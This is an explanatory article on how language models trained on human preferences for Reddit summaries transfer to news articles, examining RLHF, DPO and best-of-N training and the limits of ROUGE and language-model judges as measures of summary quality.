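# How well language models trained on human preferences summarise datasets they were not trained on

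## Training a summariser on preferences and testing it on new text

Automatic summarisation means using a computer to write a short version of a longer text. Most systems now use a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. One way to train such a model is to have it imitate summaries that people wrote. Another is to show people two summaries of the same text, ask which is better, and train the model to write the kind they prefer. Researchers call these recorded choices preference data.

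Collecting preference data takes a lot of labour, and the dataset usually used for summarisation covers only posts from the discussion site Reddit. People also want summaries of other kinds of text, especially news articles. A model trained on the Reddit data might learn to summarise in general or only to summarise Reddit posts, and researchers can't tell which until they test it on another kind of text.

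### From pretraining to PPO

Researchers at OpenAI developed the method. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four summaries and trained models on up to 60,000 such choices, separately for Reddit posts and for news. The models learned mostly to copy, and on news articles they copied whole sentences 98% of the time. The labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger models, supervised their labellers more closely, and established the sequence of steps that later experiments mostly follow.

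Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. OpenAI's models trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. A pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably summarise. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the OpenAI pipeline with open models. When given a post by a 22-year-old who had fallen for a friend while living with a girlfriend of five years, their pretrained model repeated the poster's question and then started to give advice.

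The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training on posts paired with human-written reference summaries. Each update makes the tokens of the reference summary more probable. Stiennon and colleagues saw two weaknesses in stopping there. The training loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to imitate bad reference summaries as well as good ones.

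For each post, the researchers drew summaries from several sources, including the SFT model, later versions of the trained model and the post's own reference summary, and asked a labeller which of two was better. The choice is hard enough that, on one subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. A model that predicts these choices therefore cannot get close to 100% accuracy.

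The reward model turns the judgements into a score. It is a copy of the SFT model with an extra output layer that yields one number, r(x, y), for a post x and a summary y. When a labeller preferred summary a to summary b, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Under a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, the σ term is the probability that a person prefers a to b. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If a leads by one point, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31; if a trails by one point, the loss is 1.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart in the direction the labeller chose.

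Only the differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. In the example of the 22-year-old, a reward model trained by Huang and colleagues scored the poster's own summary at −1.66, the SFT model's at −3.42 and the fully trained model's at 2.87. Taken at face value, the 4.53-point lead over the poster's means a 99% chance that a person would prefer the fully trained model's summary.

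The last step is reinforcement learning, which gives the procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes summaries, the reward model scores each finished one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model. PPO makes the tokens of a summary more probable if it scored above expectation and less probable if it scored below, and it limits the size of each adjustment. This step needs posts but no reference summaries. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

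R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability of summary y under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average of the logarithm over the summaries that the model writes is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, and their model with 6.7 billion parameters ended at a KL divergence of 14, so the average penalty was 0.7 points of reward.

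The penalty keeps the model from settling on a single high-scoring wording. It also keeps the summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data, the only ones for which there is reason to trust the scores. Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out when training a model to continue stories in a cheerful tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Training computes the penalty only on summaries of the training posts, so the objective does not directly keep the model near its reference on other text, such as news articles.

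### Best-of-N and DPO

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N summaries of the same text, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the SFT model. The distribution of selected summaries also stays close to the SFT model's, with a KL divergence of at most about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 1.8 for N = 16.

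Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used best-of-N with N = 16 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Each text therefore needed 16 summaries and 16 scorings, more computation than most people would accept in ordinary use. They included best-of-N largely as a control. It shares a reward model with RLHF, so if both beat SFT, the reward model is probably the reason, and if their results differ, the cause is how they use it. Best-of-N can also only choose from the summaries the SFT model writes, so if that model is weak on news articles, best-of-N will be limited however good the scoring is.

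*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its classification loss raises the probability of the better summary relative to the worse one. The loss still includes the reference model, which serves the same purpose as the KL penalty. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), removing reinforcement learning makes training much simpler and more stable.

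DPO learns offline, from a fixed set of summaries, while PPO learns online, from summaries that the model writes during training and that change as the model changes. This matters for transfer to new text because an offline method trained on a fixed set of Reddit summaries reinforces the same Reddit-specific patterns on every pass through the data.

### Reddit posts and news articles

The usual training set is TL;DR, a collection of about three million Reddit posts whose writers added their own short summaries, marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, kept only forums that a general reader could follow, dropped posts of more than 512 tokens, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would not dominate the judgements of quality. That left 123,169 posts, of which they set aside about 5% for validation.

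Around two thirds of the posts concern relationships, and more than half of the training set comes from one forum, r/relationships, which makes it an odd training set for a general summariser. OpenAI released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries of these posts. Kirk and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*) all trained models on them. Experiments done years apart therefore rely on the preferences of the same group of labellers, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be with fresh data.

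The usual unseen test set is CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles from the two outlets' websites. Its reference summaries are the short bullet points, called highlights, that accompany a story on the site. Stiennon and colleagues decided against training on it because copying the first three sentences of an article already gives a strong summary. Their labellers preferred those three sentences to the highlights.

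This surprised the researchers, so they checked by hand the 20 of 143 comparisons in which the labellers had favoured the opening sentences by a wide margin. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point of the article, often because their writers expected readers to have seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. In 10 of the 20, the highlights contained information that appeared nowhere in the article. The dataset's reference summaries are therefore a rather unreliable standard, which matters when a model beats them.

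Reddit TL;DR posts are informal, written in the first person, and usually end by asking for advice, whereas news articles are formal, written in the third person, and full of names, places and figures that a summary can get wrong. Articles are also much longer. Huang and colleagues had to allow for 2,021 tokens for a news article and its summary, compared with 638 for a Reddit post and its summary. The Reddit-trained models of Stiennon and colleagues took at most 512 tokens of input, so long articles lost their later paragraphs. This probably does less harm with news than it would with a short story or a court judgment, because news writers put the main facts first.

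Summary length also differs. The highlights average 314 characters, and models trained on TL;DR wrote news summaries with about half as many tokens as models trained on the highlights. Shorter summaries cover less, and raters care a good deal about coverage. A Reddit-trained model can therefore get lower ratings on news because it learned to write short summaries under the 24-to-48-token limit, regardless of how well it picks out what is important.

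The criteria for a good summary also differ between the datasets. OpenAI told its labellers that a summary of a Reddit post should serve the same purpose as the post, so if the poster asks for advice, the summary should too. For news, it told them to give this less weight and to be more lenient about sentences that did not flow, since the highlights were bullet points. A model that has learned to end summaries with "What should I do?" has therefore learned a habit that suits Reddit posts but not news articles.

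### Three kinds of unseen text

Researchers use "unseen" for at least three different tests. The least demanding uses held-out posts from the training dataset, which come from the same forums and have the same length limit and the same sort of reference summary as the training posts. A drop in quality on this test suggests that the model has overfitted to its training posts. Even on this test, a reward model may have to judge summaries from sources that were not in its training data. Huang and colleagues counted 47 distinct pairings of summary sources in the training comparisons and 241 in the validation comparisons.

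A harder test uses a held-out slice, a type of post that the experimenter keeps out of training altogether. Kirk and colleagues split TL;DR in three ways, by length, by sentiment and by relationship content. For the relationship split, they trained on 63,324 posts and tested on 3,014 from outside the training slice. Such a test is useful because it changes fairly little at a time. The topic is no longer relationships, but the text is still a Reddit post and the summary is still by the post's author.

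Moving to another dataset changes the topic, the register, the length and the standard for a good summary all at once. Researchers call the training dataset the source and the new one the target, or speak of "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" tests. Changing the dataset is the closest of the three to how people use a summariser, on whatever text they have. It is also the hardest to interpret, because if the score falls, researchers cannot tell from the score alone which change caused it.

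If an experimenter chooses training settings, such as the learning rate, by checking which do best on news, the news data has influenced training and is no longer a fair test of how the model handles new text. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on Reddit data alone, reasoning that in practice a developer would have no examples of the new kind of text to tune on.

A model fine-tuned without news articles may still have been pretrained on many of them, possibly including some from the test set. Pretraining data usually includes a lot of news. OpenAI's, for instance, drew on Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web. Good news summaries may therefore owe more to pretraining than to any transfer of preferences. Comparing the preference-trained model with the pretrained and SFT models on the same articles would show how much preference training adds.

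### The generalisation gap

The most common single number for transfer is the generalisation gap:

gap = score on the source dataset − score on the target dataset

The score can be anything measured the same way on both datasets. Kirk et al. and Karouzos et al. use the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's summary to the reference summary. A small gap means the model keeps most of its score on the new text. A negative gap means it scores higher on the new text than on the old.

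The gap doesn't measure how good the summaries are. Suppose two models are both trained on Reddit posts. Model A's summaries beat the reference summaries in 32% of comparisons on Reddit and 30% on news, a gap of 2 points. Model B's win 80% on Reddit and 55% on news, a gap of 25 points. Judged by the gap, A generalises far better, but its gap is small because its win rate on Reddit was already low and had little room to fall. B is still the better choice for summarising news, because its win rate there is higher.

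A model can have a larger gap between its win rates on Reddit and news than another model and still win more often on news. Karouzos and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B, an open model, had a gap of only 2.64 points before any fine-tuning and won 39% of its comparisons on news. Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, had a gap of 31.78 points after SFT and DPO on Reddit data, but it won 58% on news. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, when Llama won 45% on Reddit and 16% on news. Training on Reddit data added less than 3 points to the gap and raised the win rate on news by 42 points.

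The two scores also do not measure quite the same thing, because the model competes with the poster's own summary on Reddit and with a journalist's highlights on news. If the highlights are poor, the news score rises and the gap shrinks even though the model is no better at news. Kirk and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also comparing two models directly on the same texts, once on the source and once on the target. If one model's share of wins rises on the target, it has held up better than its rival, and this result does not depend on the quality of the reference summaries.

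## What ROUGE scores show about transfer

For many years researchers compared summarisers mostly by ROUGE, a family of scores based on how many words a summary shares with a human-written reference summary. A program can calculate ROUGE for thousands of summaries without human raters, and the early experiments on preference training routinely reported it. ROUGE is a poor guide to transfer because a summary scores low if it is short or words the facts differently from the reference, and Reddit-trained models write short summaries of news.

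### How ROUGE counts

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced the scores. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words and ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. Each has three versions:

precision = matches / number of words (or pairs) in the summary

recall = matches / number of words (or pairs) in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

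Precision is the share of the summary that also appears in the reference, recall is the share of the reference that also appears in the summary, and F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either is low. ROUGE-L replaces the count of matches with the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

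A false summary can score higher on ROUGE than a true one, because ROUGE measures how much of the wording matches a reference summary. Suppose the reference is "storm closes airport for two days" and a model falsely writes "storm closes airport for two hours". Five of the six words match, so precision, recall and F1 on ROUGE-1 are all 0.83. ROUGE-L is also 0.83, and ROUGE-2 is 0.80 because four of the five word pairs match. Another model writes "flights halted until Thursday after severe weather", which may well be true, but it scores 0 on all three metrics because it shares no words with the reference.

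The three scores differ in how much word order matters. If the reference summary is "Storm closes airport for two days", then "For two days storm closes airport" scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1, 0.80 on ROUGE-2 and 0.50 on ROUGE-L. None of the three compares the summary with the article.

### The length ceiling

If a Reddit-trained model writes a 30-token summary of a news article whose reference summary has 60 tokens, its F1 can be at most 0.67. Even if every token matches, giving a precision of 1.0, the summary covers only half of the reference, so recall is 0.5.

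The effect is not confined to perfect summaries. If a summary has m tokens and the reference has n, the formulas above reduce to

F1 = precision × 2m / (m + n)

A ROUGE F1 score is precision multiplied by a factor that depends only on the lengths of the summary and the reference. For a 30-token summary and a 60-token reference, this factor is 0.67, so the summary scores 0.27 if 40% of its tokens match. A 60-token summary with the same precision scores 0.40, which is 50% higher, even though the model that wrote it is no more likely to choose a word that the reference contains.

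Stiennon and colleagues measured the average length of summaries of news articles. Their largest supervised model trained on Reddit wrote 127 characters, their largest human feedback model wrote 175, and a supervised model trained on the articles' highlights wrote 300. The highlights themselves averaged 314. If characters stand in for words, the models' length factors are about 0.58, 0.72 and 0.98. A model trained on news therefore has a large advantage in ROUGE that is unrelated to how well it picks out the important facts.

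Switching to ROUGE precision or recall does not remove the effect of summary length. Recall favours long summaries. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that precision favours concise ones, even if they leave out relevant details. It would be fairer to compare both models on summaries of the same length.

### Early scores for preference-trained models

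Ziegler and colleagues reported ROUGE scores for models they had trained separately on Reddit posts and on news. This did not test transfer, but the results can be used to check whether ROUGE ranked the models sensibly, because the researchers also had people compare the models' summaries and themselves checked 30 summaries per model and dataset for accuracy. The ROUGE figures below are averages of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the share of news articles on which labellers preferred the model with preference training alone to the model in that row.

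| Model | ROUGE, Reddit | ROUGE, news | Accurate news summaries | Preference training alone wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 10.6 | 20.6 | 6 of 30 | 91% |
| Supervised | 11.9 | 31.1 | 19 of 30 | 80% |
| Preference training alone | 11.2 | 28.7 | 29 of 30 | – |
| Supervised, then preference training | 12.5 | 31.6 | 20 of 30 | 74% |

On both datasets, the model trained only on preferences scored lower on ROUGE than the supervised models, but the labellers strongly preferred its summaries. They tended to favour copied sentences, so their judgement could have been at fault, but the accuracy check also contradicts the ROUGE ranking. The model trained only on preferences copied nearly everything and was almost always accurate, while the supervised models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or joining sentences in ways that made them false. Such errors lower ROUGE scores only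 slightly, as the example of the two-hour storm shows.

The supervised models also had an advantage on ROUGE, which measures how closely a summary resembles a reference summary, because they had learned to imitate reference summaries. Preference training by itself did not use the references. Any ROUGE comparison of SFT with preference training has this bias, at least on the dataset that supplied the SFT examples.

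The table also shows that the news references are easier to match than the Reddit ones, which is a problem for calculating a generalisation gap. The pretrained model, which was not fine-tuned on either dataset, scored 10 points higher on news than on Reddit. Copying the first three sentences scored 31.6 on news and 11.8 on Reddit. A model could therefore be much worse at summarising news than Reddit posts and still have a higher ROUGE score on news. ROUGE can at most compare two models on the same articles.

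Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to compare human feedback models with supervised models, all trained only on Reddit. The human feedback models scored slightly lower on Reddit posts but higher on news articles, where labellers also rated them higher. Some of their lead on news probably comes from length, since the largest human feedback model wrote longer summaries than its supervised counterpart. At equal precision, the difference in length alone would make its ROUGE score about a quarter higher.

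Supervised models trained on the news highlights scored much higher than either Reddit-trained method, although labellers rated the best Reddit-trained model almost as highly as one of the news-trained models. ROUGE therefore ranked the two Reddit-trained methods correctly but greatly exaggerated how far they fell short of a model trained on news.

OpenAI also used ROUGE to look for side effects of training on human feedback. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models on human demonstrations and rankings to make InstructGPT, which follows written instructions. Their prompts came mostly from users of OpenAI's models, and only about 4% asked for a summary. Reinforcement learning with PPO made the models worse at several other tasks. The largest model's score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from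 64.3 to 43.7. It recovered to 59.9 when the researchers mixed training on ordinary pretraining text into PPO, a variant they called PPO-ptx.

Summarisation did not show the same loss. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, had a ROUGE-L score of 0.196 before fine-tuning, 0.225 after SFT, 0.227 after PPO and 0.220 with PPO-ptx. Most of the gain came from SFT, and there was no loss for the pretraining text in PPO-ptx to reverse. Compared with SFT, PPO raised the score by 0.020 in the smallest model and lowered it by 0.004 in the middle one, so preference training had no consistent effect here.

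These figures are weak evidence. The results table gives the same numbers for CNN/DailyMail and TL;DR, to three decimal places, for all twelve models. One row is almost certainly a copy of the other, so the results for one dataset are missing and the reader can't tell which. The researchers also cut every output at the first line break, so a two-paragraph summary lost its second paragraph before scoring.

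Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) got a more impressive result with books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained GPT-3 models to summarise short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covers the whole book. They trained the models with demonstrations and human comparisons on books that were mostly fiction, then tested them on BookSum, a separate dataset of book-length texts with reference summaries.

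Wu and colleagues' best model by ROUGE-1, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on other data, scored 43.2 on BookSum. It beat T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned on BookSum, which scored 39.5. Size probably explains much of the difference, because a 6-billion-parameter version of Wu and colleagues' model, trained by the same method, scored only 36.8. The comparison also lacks a supervised version of their model, so it cannot show how much the human comparisons contributed. Wu and colleagues also could not rule out that BookSum's texts were in the pretraining data.

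The length ceiling affected this test too. The model's final summaries were much shorter than BookSum's references, so the researchers instead scored a longer text made by joining the summaries from the previous stage. This was reasonable, but it means the ROUGE score is for a text that users of the system would not normally read. Human readers judged the final summaries for a different set of 40 popular books and on average found them clearly worse than human-written ones. The summaries often read like lists of events, a flaw that has little effect on ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap.

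### How often ROUGE agreed with people

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues tested how well ROUGE predicts human preferences. They showed labellers two summaries of the same text, asked which was better, and counted how often the labellers chose the one with the higher ROUGE score. For Reddit summaries from the supervised models, this happened in about 57% of pairs. For summaries from the human feedback model, it fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The reward model predicted the labellers' choice in 62% of those pairs, and labellers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, so the pairs were hard to judge, though it was possible to do better than chance.

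The pattern was similar on news. ROUGE agreed with labellers on 55% of pairs of summaries from a supervised model trained on CNN/DailyMail. The larger reward model, trained only on judgements of Reddit summaries, agreed with them on 67%. Even the rule "choose the longer summary" did better than ROUGE, at 62%.

This is a hard test because both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same sampling settings, so they often differed little. Telling a good model from a bad one over thousands of articles is easier because random errors average out, and the 50% figure does not prove that ROUGE would fail at that. It does show that, among summaries from a preference-trained model, a higher ROUGE score did not indicate a better summary. A researcher choosing between two well-trained models faces much the same problem.

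In a second experiment, the researchers used ROUGE to select summaries. They used best-of-N sampling, drawing up to 2,048 summaries from a supervised model of 1.3 billion parameters and keeping the one scored highest by either ROUGE or one of several reward models. Labellers then compared the selected summaries with the reference summaries. Selecting by ROUGE improved quality only a little. The rate at which labellers preferred the selected summaries peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than with any of the reward models, then fell faster as N grew.

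ROUGE did worse than the reward models in this comparison, even though it appeared to have an unfair advantage, since calculating it requires the reference summary, which the reward models were not given. Among a couple of thousand samples, the one that shares the most words with a particular reference may do so by luck, or by repeating the reference's weaknesses.

Some researchers have nevertheless trained models directly on ROUGE. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports PPO experiments on CNN/DailyMail that used ROUGE as the reward instead of a model of human preferences. The resulting models roughly matched supervised ones on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. These scores show that the optimisation worked, but they are not an independent check on the summaries because the models were trained to increase ROUGE.

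### Human ratings of summaries by newer models

Newer comparisons with human ratings suggest that ROUGE measures quality less well on more fluent summaries than on those from the models in OpenAI's 2020 study, which are small by present standards.

*References Matter* (2025) found weak or no correlation between ROUGE and ratings of individual summaries in both sets of ratings it used, and the correlation was generally lower for large language models. The older set covers 16 summarisers that predate these models, on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. For the newer set, three master's students in computational linguistics rated human-written summaries and summaries by Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, for 48 documents in 12 genres. They scored coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5.

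Part of the reason may be that the newer models' average ratings were all high and close together, between 4.07 and 4.82. When nearly every summary is good, even a sound metric will correlate poorly with small differences in opinion. But researchers now need a metric for summaries of this quality. The raters also usually rated the models' summaries higher than the human ones, so similarity to a human reference is a doubtful goal.

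The same study found that ROUGE scores depend heavily on who wrote the reference summary. The researchers scored each human-written summary against the other human summaries of the same text. For CNN/DailyMail, where each article had one original set of highlights and ten newly written summaries, the average ROUGE-L score was 28.5 out of 100. A score near 30 can therefore be as good as a person's. For a single article, the ROUGE-1 scores of the human summaries differed by about 35 points on average, while the scores of all the models' summaries differed by less than 20.

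The choice of reference summary can change how ROUGE ranks models. In one study, two ROUGE rankings of the same summarisers agreed only weakly or moderately when each used a different randomly chosen reference per article. ROUGE needed five to ten references per article to be as stable as single-reference BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. CNN/DailyMail normally has one reference per article, so if two preference-trained models differ by a point or two of ROUGE on news articles, highlights written by a different journalist could easily reverse their order.

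In the older ratings, ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was generally higher for whole systems than for single summaries, and using more references strengthened it. With the newer models, extra references did not improve the correlation for single summaries, and four systems were too few to test rankings.

Work in other languages and on other kinds of text mostly agrees. In *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for language models in Arabic, three judges rated the answers of 22 models to 254 questions, and their ratings correlated very poorly with a version of ROUGE-L. The questions cover several tasks besides summarisation, so this is only indirect evidence about summaries. The correlation generally improved when the researchers first used a language model to extract the actual answer from each output. An output that opens with a sentence about what the model is going to do loses precision for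 those extra words, and fine-tuning can change that habit without changing the summary itself.

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics and several language model evaluators with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries. The seven datasets ranged from short news stories to legal and government documents of up to 27,000 words. Scores based on word overlap, including ROUGE, correlated weakly or even negatively with the ratings. However, the researchers describe their task as judging a summary from the source document without a reference. If they also calculated ROUGE without references, it measured how much of the source a summary repeated, and the result is less relevant to how transfer experiments use ROUGE. They also cite earlier findings that people much preferred summaries from GPT-3 to those from older fine-tuned models, although GPT-3 had significantly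 lower ROUGE scores.

Researchers still used ROUGE in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that *References Matter* surveyed, mostly because it is simple, takes little compute and is easy to reproduce.

### What ROUGE can still detect

A large, sudden fall in ROUGE is worth investigating. If a model scores 0.35 on a fixed set of news articles and 0.10 after another round of training, it may have started to produce empty outputs, repeated phrases or text in the wrong format. A person reading the outputs would notice this, but a training run can produce hundreds of versions of the model whose outputs nobody reads. A simpler check, from *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, is to look for an average of exactly 0 or 1 over a large dataset, which usually means a mistake in the code.

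Such comparisons are meaningful only if the articles, references, length limit and sampling settings stay the same. Stiennon and colleagues found that the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, often had a significant effect on ROUGE. For their supervised models on Reddit, lowering it made more difference than using a larger model. Ziegler and colleagues could not compare their Reddit scores with a public leaderboard, partly because the leaderboard used an unofficial implementation of ROUGE.

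Counting the words that a summary shares with its source text, instead of with the reference, is also a good way to detect copying. A summary made entirely of copied sentences has a precision of 1.0. Stiennon and colleagues checked for copying with a measure similar to ROUGE-L, based on pairs of words that appear in the same order in the summary and the article. Their largest human feedback model copied 46% of its word pairs on Reddit posts and 51% on news, while the supervised model of the same size copied 49% and 57%. Both copied more on the unfamiliar news text, but preference training did not make this worse, despite the copying that Ziegler and colleagues had found earlier. Among smaller models, those trained on human feedback copied more on news than the supervised ones, at 65% compared with 60%.

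Overlap can also help to check other measures. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) sorted pairs of human and generated summaries by how many word sequences they shared, then asked language models to choose the better summary in each pair. Most of the models preferred the generated summary more strongly when it shared fewer word sequences with the human one. Researchers who use a language model as the judge can sort their own pairs the same way to check for this pattern.

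## Win rates judged by a language model

Since 2023, most transfer experiments have used a language model as a judge to pick the better of two summaries of the same text, as a human labeller would. Unlike ROUGE, a judge can reward an accurate summary that shares no words with the reference. But features unrelated to quality also influence its choices, and researchers have compared those choices with people's more thoroughly on Reddit posts than on news articles.

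### How the comparison works

For each text, a program gives the judge, a language model, a prompt containing the text, the trained model's summary and the reference summary. The summaries are labelled A and B in random order, so the label does not reveal which one a person wrote. The judge then chooses one. If the trained model's summary wins 290 of 500 comparisons, its win rate is 58%.

Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write one sentence comparing the two summaries before it chose between them. These sentences sometimes show that its choice was wrong. In a related test on chat replies, a user asked what 7 plus 2 is. The DPO model answered nine and then rambled, while the reply in the dataset was "11". GPT-4 preferred "11" and called it accurate.

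Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-4, but asked it only to rank the two summaries as most people would, without an explanation. Karouzos and colleagues used the same wording with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

### Two prompts and a human check on Reddit

Rafailov and colleagues first used a simple prompt, asking GPT-4 which summary better covered the most important points of the forum post. They found that it chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they wrote a second prompt that added the condition "without including unimportant or irrelevant details" and the sentence "A good summary is both precise and concise."

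To choose between the prompts, the researchers recruited 25 volunteers, mostly current or recent Stanford students in technical subjects. The volunteers compared three models' summaries of Reddit posts with those from a PPO model at temperature 0, its best setting. One of the three was the same PPO model at temperature 1, where its output is more random and much worse.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO, temperature 1 |
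|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 (simple) agrees with a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 (concise) agrees with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 65% | – | 87% |

The choice of prompt changed the main result. DPO lost narrowly to PPO with the simple prompt but won with the concise one, as it did when the volunteers judged. The researchers used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones, though GPT-4 still gave SFT a win rate 11 points lower than people did.

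GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which the researchers took as support for using it as a judge. But agreement can also be high because one side wins most comparisons. People rejected the PPO summaries at temperature 1 in 83% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose the other summary would have agreed with them 83% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed 85% or 86% of the time. The SFT comparison is better evidence that GPT-4 can tell good summaries from bad, because it agreed with people 77% to 79% of the time, while always choosing the other summary would have given 57% agreement.

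Newer judges are also sensitive to prompt wording. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the same comparisons with and without the option of declaring a tie. When a judge picked a winner both times, it changed its choice in 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. Some of this is random variation, because two of the judges can give different answers to identical prompts.

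### The standard error of a win rate

A win rate based on a sample of texts would come out slightly differently on another sample. The standard error gives the typical size of this difference:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the win rate and n is the number of independent comparisons. Volunteers preferred DPO in 58% of 272 comparisons, so the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 272) = 0.030, or 3 percentage points. The true win rate probably lies within two standard errors, between 52% and 64%.

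That range is too narrow, because the 272 judgements cover only about 150 pairs of summaries, most judged by two people. If the two always agreed, the second judgement would add no information, so the effective sample size would be 150 and the standard error 4 points. The range would then run from 50% to 66%, and DPO's lead over PPO would be barely distinguishable from a tie.

The generalisation gap is noisier than either of the win rates it comes from. If the two win rates come from separate samples, the gap's standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With 500 comparisons on each dataset and win rates near 50%, each win rate has a standard error of 2.2 points and the gap has a standard error of 3.2 points. A difference of 3 points between two methods' gaps is therefore weak evidence that one method transfers better. Halving the standard error takes four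 times as many texts. Adding texts does not correct a judge's consistent bias or reduce the variation between training runs.

### Reference summaries as a moving bar

Win rates on Reddit and news are not directly comparable, because they are measured against different reference summaries. Suppose a language model summarises both kinds of text equally well, and the news references match its summaries in quality while the Reddit references are one point worse on the Bradley–Terry scale. The language model would then win 50% of its comparisons on news and 73% on Reddit, a difference due entirely to the references.

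A result from Karouzos and colleagues suggests that something like this happens in practice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only on news articles and their highlights, yet it won 66% of its comparisons on Reddit and 55% on news. This is probably because posters' own summaries are easier to beat than journalists' highlights, at least with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Unfamiliarity with Reddit posts cannot explain why the model scored higher on them.

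But the highlights are not hard to beat either. In 2020, OpenAI's labellers rated them 5.54 out of 7 on average, and rated the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Part of that lead came from length, but the opening sentences still scored 5.68 after a correction for it. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-5-nano compare the highlights with 200 summaries by a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and it chose the Llama summary 96.5% of the time.

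References in some other datasets are much harder to beat. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human reference summaries with those of five much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its five datasets included very long documents, groups of documents and texts in 24 languages. Human raters ranked the reference above a given model's summary in 66% to 90% of cases, and a panel of language models did so in 70% to 95%. Llama-3.3-70B's higher win rate doesn't show that it summarises better than GPT-5.4, because it was compared with weaker references and by a different judge.

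Equal differences in win rate can also reflect unequal differences in quality. In the Bradley–Terry model, a method that improves by one point over an evenly matched opponent raises its win rate from 50% to 73%. A second point raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. A fall from 95% to 88% therefore reflects as large a loss of quality as a fall from 73% to 50%. A method with very high win rates on both datasets can have a small gap between them partly for this reason.

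The judges have also changed over the years. A DPO model won 36% of its comparisons on CNN/DailyMail in 2023, with GPT-4 as judge, and another won 58% in 2026, with GPT-5-nano. The 22-point difference combines the effects of a newer base model, a different training set-up and a different judge, and nobody can separate these without running both judges on the same summaries. Zarei and colleagues ran four judges on the same summaries. GPT-4o-mini gave those written by one model, Qwen3-235B, a win rate 13 to 16 points above the other judges' average, while GPT-OSS-120b gave them a win rate 10 to 15 points below. It is therefore safer to rank models within one experiment than to compare win rates from different experiments.

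### Checking the judge on the new dataset

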